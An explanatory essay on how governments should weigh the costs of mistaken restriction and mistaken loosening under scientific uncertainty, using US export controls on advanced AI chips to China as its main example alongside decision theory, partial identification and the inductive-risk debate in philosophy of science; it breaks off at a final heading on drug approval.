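# Deciding on restrictions under scientific uncertainty: error costs, irreversibility and review before loosening

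## What are the two ways to be wrong about a restriction?

Governments often have to decide whether to keep or loosen a restriction before anyone can measure the harm it is meant to prevent. A restriction here is a rule that forbids an activity or requires a licence for it, and loosening means removing the rule or making it easier to satisfy. This problem has long arisen in drug approval, chemicals and climate policy. The tools for thinking about it come mostly from economics, philosophy and decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain.

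A current example is the sale of advanced AI chips, which companies use to train and run large AI models, from the United States to China. Until January 2026, American officials by default refused licences to sell chips like Nvidia's H200 to Chinese buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, replaced that default with case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under the looser policy, a seller must certify, among other things, that its exports will not delay orders from American customers and that it will ship no more than half as much of the product to China and Macau as to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory must also test the chips before they leave the country.

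Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued for the sales, saying they would tie China to American chips and slow down China's own chipmakers. *Business opportunity or security threat?* (Myre, 2026) contrasts this with the view of Dmitri Alperovitch, founder of the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, who expects the Chinese military and intelligence services to use the chips against American interests. How much harm to expect depends heavily on marginal compute, the computing power the chips would add to what Chinese developers already have, and on how much it would improve what they can do. Nobody can say how large that improvement is, because nobody can observe the same developer both with and without the chips. The preamble to the January rule includes estimates that the change will bring 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork, but no estimate of what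 the chips would add to Chinese AI capability.

### The payoff table

In the simplest case, the government can loosen the restriction or keep it, and the additional chips either would or would not raise the rival's capability enough to cause the feared harm. Two of the four possible outcomes are errors. Mistaken loosening is loosening the restriction when the additional chips would cause the harm, and mistaken restriction is keeping it when they would not.

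The following numbers are invented to illustrate the problem and are not estimates of actual chips, revenues or harms. Suppose that loosening the restriction brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, or 20 in total. If marginal compute matters, loosening also causes a harm of 100. Keeping the restriction has a payoff of 0 whether or not marginal compute matters, because the other payoffs are measured relative to it. The probability that marginal compute matters is p.

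| | Marginal compute matters (probability p) | Marginal compute does not matter (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| **Loosen** | 20 − 100 = −80 (mistaken loosening) | 20 |
| **Keep** | 0 | 0 (mistaken restriction) |

The loss from an error, which decision theorists call regret, is the difference between the best outcome the government could have got in that state and the outcome it got. If marginal compute matters, keeping the restriction is best and yields 0, while loosening it yields −80, so the loss from mistaken loosening is L = 80. This loss is 80 rather than 100 because selling brings its benefits even when it is a mistake. If marginal compute does not matter, loosening the restriction is best and yields 20, while keeping it yields 0, so the loss from mistaken restriction is C = 20.

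A mistaken restriction is easy to overlook in such a table. Its cell contains a zero, as does the cell for correctly keeping the restriction, so the loss appears only in comparison with the 20 in the row above. The loss is similarly easy to miss outside the table, because a sale that never took place leaves little trace.

Under these definitions, whether a decision was an error depends on the state of the world, not on how carefully it was made. A government can loosen a restriction on excellent evidence and still be wrong, or keep one for bad reasons and be right. A single outcome is therefore poor evidence of how well a government makes decisions.

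In the chip case, the benefits of loosening are easier to measure than the harms. They include the dependence on American products that Huang hopes for and the stronger "American technology ecosystem" that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler described in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release. Those benefits are vague, but another is revenue, which companies report. Nvidia made $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. A company's revenue is at best a rough guide to what a country gains, but there is no comparable figure for the harms.

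The table also leaves out details that matter in the chip case. It treats loosening as a single act with a fixed result, but a licence only gives permission to sell. Myre reports that by May 2026 the administration had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*), and Nvidia later said that it had stopped selling licensed H200s. A government can evidently loosen a rule and for some time get little of either the benefit or the harm. The table also simplifies the states, since additional chips could matter a little or a great deal, and the choices, since the January rule lies somewhere between a ban and free sale. A more realistic table would have more rows and columns,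 but a government could still go wrong in the same two directions.

### Risk, uncertainty and partial identification

How the government should use the table depends on what it knows about p, and it can be ignorant of p in different ways.

The mildest form is risk, where the chooser does not know what will happen but does know the probabilities. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) used the word only for cases where people can work out how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records, as with fires. An insurer does not know which house will burn, but it knows roughly how many will, and pooling many houses turns the losses into an ordinary expense. If p could be estimated from past records in this way and came to 0.1, loosening would be worth 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 10 on average, and the government could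 go ahead with it.

Knight used "uncertainty" for the cases where no such group exists, because the situation is "in a high degree unique". His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works. The manufacturer measures what he can and makes an estimate, but there are too few similar factory extensions to show how often such estimates go wrong. Knight insisted that the manufacturer still forms a judgement of probability, and even a second judgement about how far to trust the first. He also thought the boundary was a matter of degree, since anyone who defines similarity loosely enough can always assemble some group of past cases. For the chip decision, one might count earlier export controls on computers or machine tools, though people would reasonably argue about whether those cases are similar enough.

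Knight conceded that when only a single, isolated case is at stake, the distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty makes no difference to conduct, because the person treats his estimate as he would treat known odds. If that is right, a government with one decision to make should enter its best guess in the table as p and decide on that basis. But Knight doubted that people often treat a case as isolated, because gains and losses partly cancel over many decisions. He allowed an exception for decisions in which someone stakes a whole fortune or a life, and people who fear the worst from chip exports would probably put those exports in that class.

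The bigger difficulty, I would say if pressed into Knight's terms, is one that his manufacturer never faces.

He has only himself to convince, while a government answers to people who hold different values of p and can each defend their own. Two people who accept the same table of invented numbers can therefore want opposite policies. Someone who puts p at 0.1 expects loosening to be worth 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 10 and favors it, while someone who puts p at 0.6 expects it to be worth 20 − 0.6 × 100 = −40 and opposes it.

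Researchers call this situation deep uncertainty, in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model that would supply them. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) treat climate policy this way in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. They assembled 100 versions of the models that economists use to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. They assigned probabilities to the uncertain parameters within each version, but not to which version is right. They then found the best emissions policy for each version and calculated the regret from following it if one of the other versions were true.

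Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much carbon caused roughly four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret was about fifteen times as high. We can therefore learn something about the relative size of L and C without agreeing on p. But the ratio depends on which models are included. Much of the asymmetry comes from versions in which warming persistently slows economic growth, and a critic who rejects those versions has grounds to reject the ratio as well. The ratio also doesn't provide a figure for chips.

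Ignorance can also come from the limits of the data. Under partial identification, data and credible assumptions narrow a quantity to a range but cannot fix it at a point. The economist Manski (2025) argues in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* that credible research on the effects of policies yields such ranges. The death penalty is a standard case. Researchers have compared homicide rates across places and years for decades without reaching consensus on whether executions deter murder. *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* attributes this difficulty to the fact that nobody can observe the outcome of the policy that a state did not adopt. Strong assumptions would produce a definite answer, but they may be false.

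Suppose, for example, that a Chinese developer buys additional chips and builds a model that scores 60 on a test marked from 0 to 100. The effect of the chips is 60 minus the score the developer would have reached without them. That second score is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 100, so based on the data alone, the effect could be anywhere between −40 and 60. If we assume that additional chips never make a model worse, the unknown score is at most 60, and the effect is between 0 and 60. If we also assume that without the chips the developer would have at least matched its previous year's score of 45, the effect is between 0 and 15.

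A range may be enough for a decision. If the feared harm begins only with a gain of 20 points, the last range is enough to decide, but the one before it is not. The conclusion then depends on the assumption about the previous year's score, which anyone who dislikes the conclusion can challenge. Manski has complained that policy analysts tend to hide this dependence by giving single-number predictions that may rest on unsupported assumptions, and that they rarely express any uncertainty about those predictions.

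### Waiting for the science

The common advice to wait until the science is settled isn't neutral, because some rule has to apply in the meantime and waiting keeps the existing one in place.

Whom the advice to wait favours depends on the policy already in place. The legal scholar Tokson argues against a version of this advice in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He was responding to *AI Snake Oil*, which held that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too uncertain to justify restricting its development. In that dispute the starting point was an absence of regulation, so waiting meant leaving developers free. For H200 chips before January 2026, the starting point was a presumption that licences would be refused, so waiting would have meant continuing to refuse them.

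A government waiting for evidence can lose out whether it keeps the restriction or loosens it. In the invented example, if it keeps the restriction for the first period and then learns that marginal compute does not matter, it has lost 10. If it loosens the restriction while it waits, it gains the 10, but it is exposed to the harm of 100 if marginal compute does matter. What it learns afterwards is much less useful if loosening is hard to reverse.

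Tokson points out that governments have long acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. He also grants that a regulation may be unjustified if the uncertain benefits it blocks outweigh the uncertain harms. That seems right, and it makes his argument narrower than it first looks. He shows that lacking precise probabilities is not a sufficient reason to refrain from restricting. Since it is not a sufficient reason to restrict either, governments still have to find some way to weigh the possible harms against the lost benefits.

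The science may also arrive too late, or never. Where a range is wide because one of the two outcomes is missing, more data of the same kind will not close it. Chips also become outdated while the research is being done. In an interview from Shenzhen, President Trump called the models he had allowed "semi-obsolete", according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*. He said that sales of Blackwell chips, one generation ahead of the H200, could go ahead in "two years or three years". By the time anyone had measured what an H200 adds, officials would probably be deciding about Blackwells.

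By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. As Eastland describes it, the act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If those chips would have done no harm, the United States would needlessly give up whatever those sales were worth.

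## Why is the effect of more computing power hard to measure?

A government deciding on H200 licences cares about security, but most of the published figures are about chips. Analysts can roughly estimate how many chips a country has. They have far less evidence about how capable an AI its developers can build with those chips, and almost none about how a more capable rival would affect American security. People who argue about chip exports often treat these three questions as one.

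### How many chips China has

Analysts often count chips in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. By that measure, the United States had more than 30 million in October 2026, according to Aqib Zakaria in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*. China had around one million of its own design, and its companies had access to almost another million in data centres abroad, mainly in Southeast Asia. Zakaria warned that "everyone's numbers are hazy".

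The choice of unit alone makes a large difference. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think-tank, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million at the end of 2025. That is a ratio of about three to one, compared with fifteen to one in Zakaria's figures. Harithas counted chips without adjusting for how powerful each one is, and Zakaria's two figures leave out the American chips inside China.

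Many Chinese chips are also in places where nobody publishes a count. The database behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only 10 to 20 percent of Chinese computing power. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think-tank, attributes nearly a quarter of China's supply to chips rented abroad and a further fifth to smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put the rented share at roughly a fifth in November 2026, after an estimate of more than a third in April. These analysts all still find that the United States has several times as much computing power as China.

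Policy will partly determine whether that stays true. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* gave two scenarios for the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. In the transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese firms rent American chips through the large American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the US government shuts down smuggling and unregulated rental and revokes the H200 licences.

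| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Transactional policy** | 7x (the peak) | 5x | 3x |
| **Strict enforcement** | 12x (up from 6x) | 17x | 5x |

By 2030, strict enforcement of the American controls raises the ratio from 5 to 17 if Chinese factories do badly, but only from 3 to 5 if they do well. The controls may also affect how well the factories do, since opponents argue that they speed up Chinese self-reliance. Rhodium Group itself expects a muddled course between the two scenarios.

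These are gaps in compute, not in capability. ChinaTalk's model of the November 2026 rule on rented chips likewise estimates how many months later Chinese firms will reach a given amount of compute, and ChinaTalk warns that the result reflects "only compute and not capability". A ratio also leaves out the absolute amounts. A Chinese industry with a seventeenth of America's compute in 2030 could still have far more than it has today.

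### From chips to capability

The obvious way to estimate how extra chips affect AI capability is to compare many models and see how performance rises with training compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Ten times as much training compute was associated with an increase of 0.79 in the log-odds of the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. That is equivalent to a rise from 50 percent to about 69 percent. If extra chips increased a Chinese developer's training compute by half and nothing else changed, the same formula implies that a model's score would rise from 50 percent to about 53 percent.

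That figure doesn't belong in the payoff table because it doesn't estimate the effect of additional compute. The relationship between compute and performance is loose. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, but for only 32 percent of the variation across all 809 models. The best models' training compute had grown nearly 5,000-fold. Even within a single developer, the more efficient models got about 41 times as much out of their compute as the less efficient ones.

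Compute also tends to grow alongside the other things that improve a model. Companies with more chips can run more experiments and hire better people. Anson Ho reports in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, pays, after adjusting for purchasing power. Mertens and colleagues allow for fixed differences between developers and for the industry's average rate of progress, but they cannot separate the effect of a company's new chips from that of the better methods it developed in the same year.

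Developers also respond to restrictions. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models on H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier American controls. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers turned to software optimisation and to models that need less compute. Outsiders see how the models perform only after this effort. If the models do well, that may be because the missing chips mattered little, or because able people spent their time working around the shortage. With more chips, some of those people would have worked on something else.

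Developers can also borrow from their rivals through distillation, training one model on another's outputs. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an attempt by the Institute for Progress to separate the effect of distillation from that of compute. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation reduces that lead by about 6.5 months. That leaves 6.5 months, close to the average seven-month lag of Chinese models since 2023, according to Epoch AI.

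The match is weak evidence because there are two unknowns and only one observed gap. A compute advantage worth nine months and distillation worth two and a half months would fit equally well, and the evidence on distillation is too thin to choose between these explanations. Ho found that DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into smaller models saved compute several-fold on one test and by orders of magnitude on another. He guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it.

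The 13 months are uncertain as well. In The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, James Sanders, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, explains that compute gaps turn into time lags because the frontier takes ever more compute, while any given level of capability takes less each year. The lag's length depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* raises the possibility of a 60-fold fall each year and also discusses an estimate of threefold. A developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute would be about eight months behind at the 60-fold rate and 30 months behind at the threefold rate.

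Even the observed gap depends on how people measure it. Epoch AI's figure of seven months is an average, and the lag has ranged from four to 14 months. ChinaTalk would add about two months, because American companies often keep their best models in-house before releasing them. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* quotes Stanford University's 2026 AI Index as finding that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7 percent ahead in March. This doesn't strictly contradict Epoch AI's estimate, because a small difference in score can take months to make up.

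An experiment would solve many of these problems, but nobody can assign chips to countries at random. The nearest substitute is a sudden change in policy, such as the one in November 2026, when the Commerce Department began requiring licences for supplying chips to foreign data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies. Soon afterwards, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the Chinese developer Zhipu had allegedly delayed releases because it lacked chips, and that the Chinese lag might grow to nine months.

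But Anthropic had tightened its defences against distillation in October, and American companies had just released stronger models. One of the main indexes for comparing models had also changed its method, and Chinese models were slightly further behind on the tests it added. If the gap between American and Chinese models widens, nobody will be able to say how much of the change came from the chips.

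### One laboratory or the whole country

Harithas, whose projections for CSIS appear above, thinks China's computing power should be judged by whether it can gather enough chips in one place for at least one laboratory to match the Americans, not by its national total. The largest American training runs at the time used about 100,000 chips, or roughly 2 percent of the 4.6 million he projected for China. A country far behind in total chips could therefore still compete at the frontier.

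If he is right, the effect of additional chips depends on who gets them. They may not improve the best Chinese model if its developer already has enough, but they may improve it a great deal if they give one laboratory as many as it needs. Harithas expects the strategy to fail in the long run, when a single model may require millions of chips. He also expects the Chinese government to hide what it has, so the US government might not learn of a major advance until one or two years later.

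There are two reasons not to dismiss national totals. First, Ho points out that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments rather than final training runs, so a laboratory with one big cluster may be able to train a frontier model but not to work out how to improve it. Second, chips have uses other than training. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim predicted in 2025 that Chinese models would match American ones that year. He still expected America's larger stock of chips to matter, because it would determine how widely the country could use AI in its economy.

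### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

How much an extra chip adds to a developer's research depends on whether people could do the chip's work instead. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well people can substitute for chips. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could set off runaway progress, but the same quantity matters for export controls.

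It is the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, written σ. In the model they used, with equal weight on the two inputs, research effort is

R = [½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where K is compute and L is labour. When σ is above 1 the inputs are substitutes, and more labour can make up for a lack of compute. When σ is below 1 they are complements, and the scarcer one holds back the other. Take an invented developer with 1 unit of compute and 100 units of labour. If σ is 2, doubling its compute raises its research effort by about 8 percent. If σ is 0.5, the same chips raise it by about 98 percent.

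Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of training compute, and looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The ratio rose steeply, giving an estimated σ of 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes.

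In a second version, they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models, because useful experiments may have to grow as models do. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. σ can't be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value near zero would make experiments and labour near-perfect complements.

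An example with invented numbers shows how the same history can support both. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth while wages stay the same, and a company responds by buying 100 times as much compute per researcher. Its purchases have risen much faster than the price has fallen, so compute looks like a good substitute for people (σ = 2). But if its largest model has also become 100 times bigger, each researcher can run only as many full-scale experiments as before, and each experiment costs ten times as much. The company still buys the same number of experiments per researcher despite the higher price, so experiments and researchers seem unable to replace each other (σ = 0).

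Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no data on each company's research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate depends on how they calculate the price of compute. In one of their checks, a different calculation reduced σ from 2.58 to 0.89. A σ below 1 means that compute and labour are complements rather than substitutes, though Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar.

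Later theoretical work has complicated the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the compute that developers use for experiments, for running AI systems and for training. A shortage of any of these, or of human researchers, could hold back progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the limit on research capacity when compute is unlimited but some tasks still need people. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and σ is below 1, the limit is L/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)), where L is human labour. With σ at 0.5, unlimited compute could raise research capacity to four times that of the human workforce if AI can do half the tasks, and to 100 times if it can do nine-tenths.

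The value of an extra chip changes as AI takes over more of the research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI contributed no research labour during the years they studied. Even a perfect estimate from that period might not apply to chips sold in 2027.

### What a lead does to security

Even if a gap in AI capability could be measured precisely, its effect on security would remain uncertain. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* gives cyberwarfare as an example. Better AI may help defenders find and repair flaws before anyone can exploit them, and hacking would then matter less. Or the best model may be able to break into anything that a weaker model defends, in which case a lead could change the balance of power.

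General capability is also an uncertain guide to particular dangers. A country could be months behind on a general index and still have caught up in the skill that worries its rival most. For example, Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, reported that its GLM-5.3 model scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding security flaws in code, against 83.8 percent for Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to selected users. Nobody had independently verified the result, and it is only one test.

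In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington who wanted stricter controls how far ahead of China the United States needed to be. None had a clear answer. Without one, it is hard to say which column of the payoff table a given shipment belongs in.

### How soon the chips would matter

Much of the disagreement about chip controls is about how fast AI will advance. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) makes the case for loosening them on these grounds. Superintelligence means AI that substantially surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. If it were close, and only the best American chips could produce it, delaying China by a few years might give the United States a permanent advantage. If it is not close, the argument goes, strict controls mainly shut American companies out of the world's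 largest chip market and leave it to Chinese ones.

The essay appeared in February 2026 and relied on the claim that AI progress had hit a wall, which has not held up. By August, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, described AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity, with capabilities doubling every seven and five months respectively. The conditional part of the Brookings argument still holds, because rapid progress need not give the leader a permanent advantage. Fist and colleagues are less sure how much automated research will speed up progress.

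Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagrees. He wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible, partly so that they can slow down for safety without China overtaking them. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent and that only a lack of compute holds them back. Rhodium Group describes this camp's wider argument that AI may soon be able to build its own successors, and that the United States has limited time to use its compute lead before that happens.

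This position is in tension with Harithas's analysis. He thinks controls have their greatest effect in the long run, once a single model requires millions of chips. If the decisive period comes sooner, China may be able to get through it with the chips it already has, provided it puts enough of them in one place.

Companies with more compute can run more AI researchers, and Ho notes that this could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stays the same. Such widening would help to tell the two sides apart. With no change in the ratio of chips, the Chinese lag should grow from seven months to ten and then to fifteen if AI research compounds, but stay roughly the same if AI is just another tool. As of April 2026 Ho saw little sign of widening, though he called this a weak guess. The test became harder to run that autumn, when the supply of chips and the opportunities for distillation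 changed at once. Anyone attempting it now would have to allow for both changes, use an index with a constant method and include models that companies have not released.

A single American company could run a cleaner test. It could hold its research compute constant, give more of the research to AI and see whether its algorithms improve faster and faster or stall until more chips arrive. Continued acceleration would support Amodei's side. A stall would support the Brookings view by making a runaway lead less likely, but it would also mean that using AI for research cannot make up for a shortage of chips, so each chip sold to a Chinese developer would be worth more to that developer.

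## How do unequal error costs set the standard of evidence?

A government that accepts the invented payoff table still has to decide how probable the harm must be before the restriction is worth keeping. If it loosens, it has a probability p of losing L, so its expected loss is pL. If it keeps the restriction, it has a probability 1 − p of losing C, and its expected loss is (1 − p)C. It should therefore keep the restriction if

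pL > (1 − p)C.

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + L) > C, and dividing by C + L gives

p > C/(C + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, at which loosening and keeping the restriction have equal expected value. With C = 20 and L = 80, it is 20/100, or 0.2. The original payoffs give the same result. At p = 0.2, loosening has an expected value of 20 − 0.2 × 100 = 0, the same as keeping the restriction.

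A restriction can therefore be justified even when the harm is probably absent. At p = 0.3 the restriction is probably a mistake, but keeping it has an expected loss of 0.7 × 20 = 14, compared with 0.3 × 80 = 24 for loosening. A government that faced many such decisions and always kept the restriction would be wrong about seven times in ten, but it would lose less than if it had always loosened.

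The government also does not need to know p exactly. It should keep the restriction if every plausible value lies between 0.3 and 0.9, and loosen it if every plausible value lies between 0.02 and 0.1. Two experts who put p at 0.3 and 0.9 therefore have no reason to disagree about the policy, even though they disagree deeply about the science. A smaller difference matters when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so experts who put p at 0.15 and 0.25 should vote differently.

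### How much the costs matter

The break-even probability depends only on how many times larger one loss is than the other. Richard Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) makes the general point that choosing between two acts requires only the ratios of certain differences in value. A government therefore has to say roughly how many times worse one error is than the other, but it doesn't have to put a dollar figure on national security.

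That judgement makes a large difference, as some variations on the invented example show.

| Benefit of loosening | Harm if marginal compute matters | C | L | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 200 | 20 | 180 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 20 | 1,980 | 0.01 |
| 40 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0.4 |
| 80 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0.8 |

In this example, C is the benefit of loosening and L is the harm minus that benefit, so the break-even probability is the benefit divided by the harm. "More likely than not" is the right standard only when the two errors are equally bad. An official who will keep a restriction only if he is at least 95 percent sure of the harm is implicitly treating mistaken restriction as 19 times as bad as mistaken loosening.

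### The costs behind a significance level

Scientists face a similar trade-off when they test hypotheses. Suppose a toxicologist gives a chemical to one group of rats and compares their tumours with those of an untreated group. A false positive would be finding harm from a harmless chemical, and a false negative would be missing a real harm. The significance level, often 5 percent, is the rate of false positives the toxicologist will accept if the chemical is harmless. With a given number of rats, a stricter level means fewer false positives but more false negatives. Using more rats could reduce both, but the philosopher Heather Douglas notes in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that a two-year cancer study of 200 rats cost roughly $3 million.

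To see how costs come in, suppose that a regulator keeps a restriction if a test finds harm and loosens it otherwise. Harm and no harm are equally likely beforehand, and C and L are again 20 and 80. If the test has a false-positive rate of 5 percent and a false-negative rate of 20 percent, the expected loss is

0.5 × 0.05 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.20 × 80 = 8.5.

With a more lenient cut-off, the same data could give a false-positive rate of 20 percent and a false-negative rate of 5 percent. The expected loss is then

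0.5 × 0.20 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 80 = 4.

The lenient cut-off reduces the expected loss by more than half. If the loss were 80 from mistaken restriction and 20 from mistaken loosening, the 5 percent level would be better by the same margin. Anyone who uses 5 percent everywhere is therefore judging how large the loss from each error is, even if they only accepted the default in a statistics package.

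The hypothesis being tested determines whom a strict standard of evidence protects. In toxicology, false positives tend to produce too much regulation and false negatives too little, so a strict standard favours the chemical's manufacturer. In drug approval, a positive finding means that the drug works and companies may sell it, so a strict standard protects patients from useless drugs but also keeps some effective drugs from patients they would have helped.

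The probability that a statistically significant finding is wrong depends on the significance level, on how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand, and on how often the test detects a real effect. A 5 percent significance level therefore does not mean a 5 percent chance of error, and it is not directly comparable with the break-even probability of 0.2.

### Who should weigh the costs?

If the standard of evidence depends on costs, scientists who declare a hypothesis established seem to be making a moral judgement. This is the argument from inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The philosopher Rudner (1953) gave its classic statement in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. He argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses but evidence never completely verifies one, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends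 on how serious a mistake would be. On this view, people should demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. He also quoted a remark in a statistics textbook that there was "nothing sacred" about the usual significance levels.

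Safety engineers already require more evidence when a failure would do more harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) notes that going from everyday reliability to aviation reliability takes a massive increase in rigour and evidence.

Jeffrey accepted that standards should vary with the stakes but denied that scientists should set them. In his example, scientists test a sample of polio vaccine and find no active virus. The evidence may be strong enough to justify a vet giving the vaccine to pet monkeys but not a doctor giving it to children. Accepting that the vaccine is safe would suit the vet but not the doctor, and rejecting it would do the reverse. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probability that the vaccine is safe and let the doctor and the vet each apply their own error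 costs. Under the break-even rule, analysts likewise supply p, and officials who answer to the public supply C and L.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which again requires judging whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any other hypotheses, though he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. He also admitted that his account does not much resemble science as practised, since electrodynamics textbooks present Maxwell's equations without attaching probabilities to them.

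Douglas's answer to Jeffrey is more troublesome in practice because it concerns choices that scientists make before they have any probability to report. Her main example is a 1978 study by Dow Chemical toxicologists that regulators relied on heavily when setting dioxin limits. Pathologists have examined the study's slides of female rat livers at least three times, and their tumour counts differ. In 1990, for the third examination, a contractor assembled seven pathologists at the paper industry's request. They couldn't agree on how to classify some slides, so they took majority votes. The new count led Maine to relax its regulation.

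A pathologist will tend to understate the danger by calling every borderline growth harmless, or overstate it by calling them all cancerous. Hiding each rat's dose from the pathologist would help only partly, because the livers of rats on the higher doses also showed visible signs of poisoning. The probability of cancer that an official sees already reflects these decisions, and the official may not know that anyone made them.

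Estimates of marginal compute involve similar decisions. Whitfill and Wu tested whether researchers can make up for missing chips, and got opposite answers depending on whether they counted raw compute or experiments near the scale of the largest models. An analyst who reports only one of these answers has largely determined p before anyone discusses error costs.

Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that for practical reasons science advisers cannot avoid value judgements, partly because of the form in which they must report their results. If an official asks for "unlikely", "possible" or "likely", for example, an adviser with a borderline estimate has to choose a word, and each choice risks a different error.

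Some philosophers, including Brian MacGillivray, still defend the value-free ideal, at least for risk assessment. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) replied to him in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that some trade-offs in inquiry have no formal solution. That seems true of the borderline slides, since no formula determines how to classify them. But it doesn't follow that analysts should adjust their estimates to favour the safer error.

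If analysts adjusted their estimates for the costs of error, the government could count the same cost twice. Suppose an analyst believes that p is 0.15 but reports 0.25, because mistaken loosening would be so much worse than mistaken restriction. An official who has set the threshold at 0.2 for the same reason will then keep the restriction, even though loosening was worth 20 − 0.15 × 100 = 5 at the analyst's real estimate. Analysts can avoid this by reporting the estimate under each defensible choice (0.1 if they count raw compute, say, and 0.3 if they count experiments) and letting the official weigh the costs of error. This preserves most of Jeffrey's division of labour while accepting Douglas's point that the choices exist. It works less well when there are hundreds of small choices, and someone still has to decide which ones are defensible.

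### Pricing the errors in drug approval

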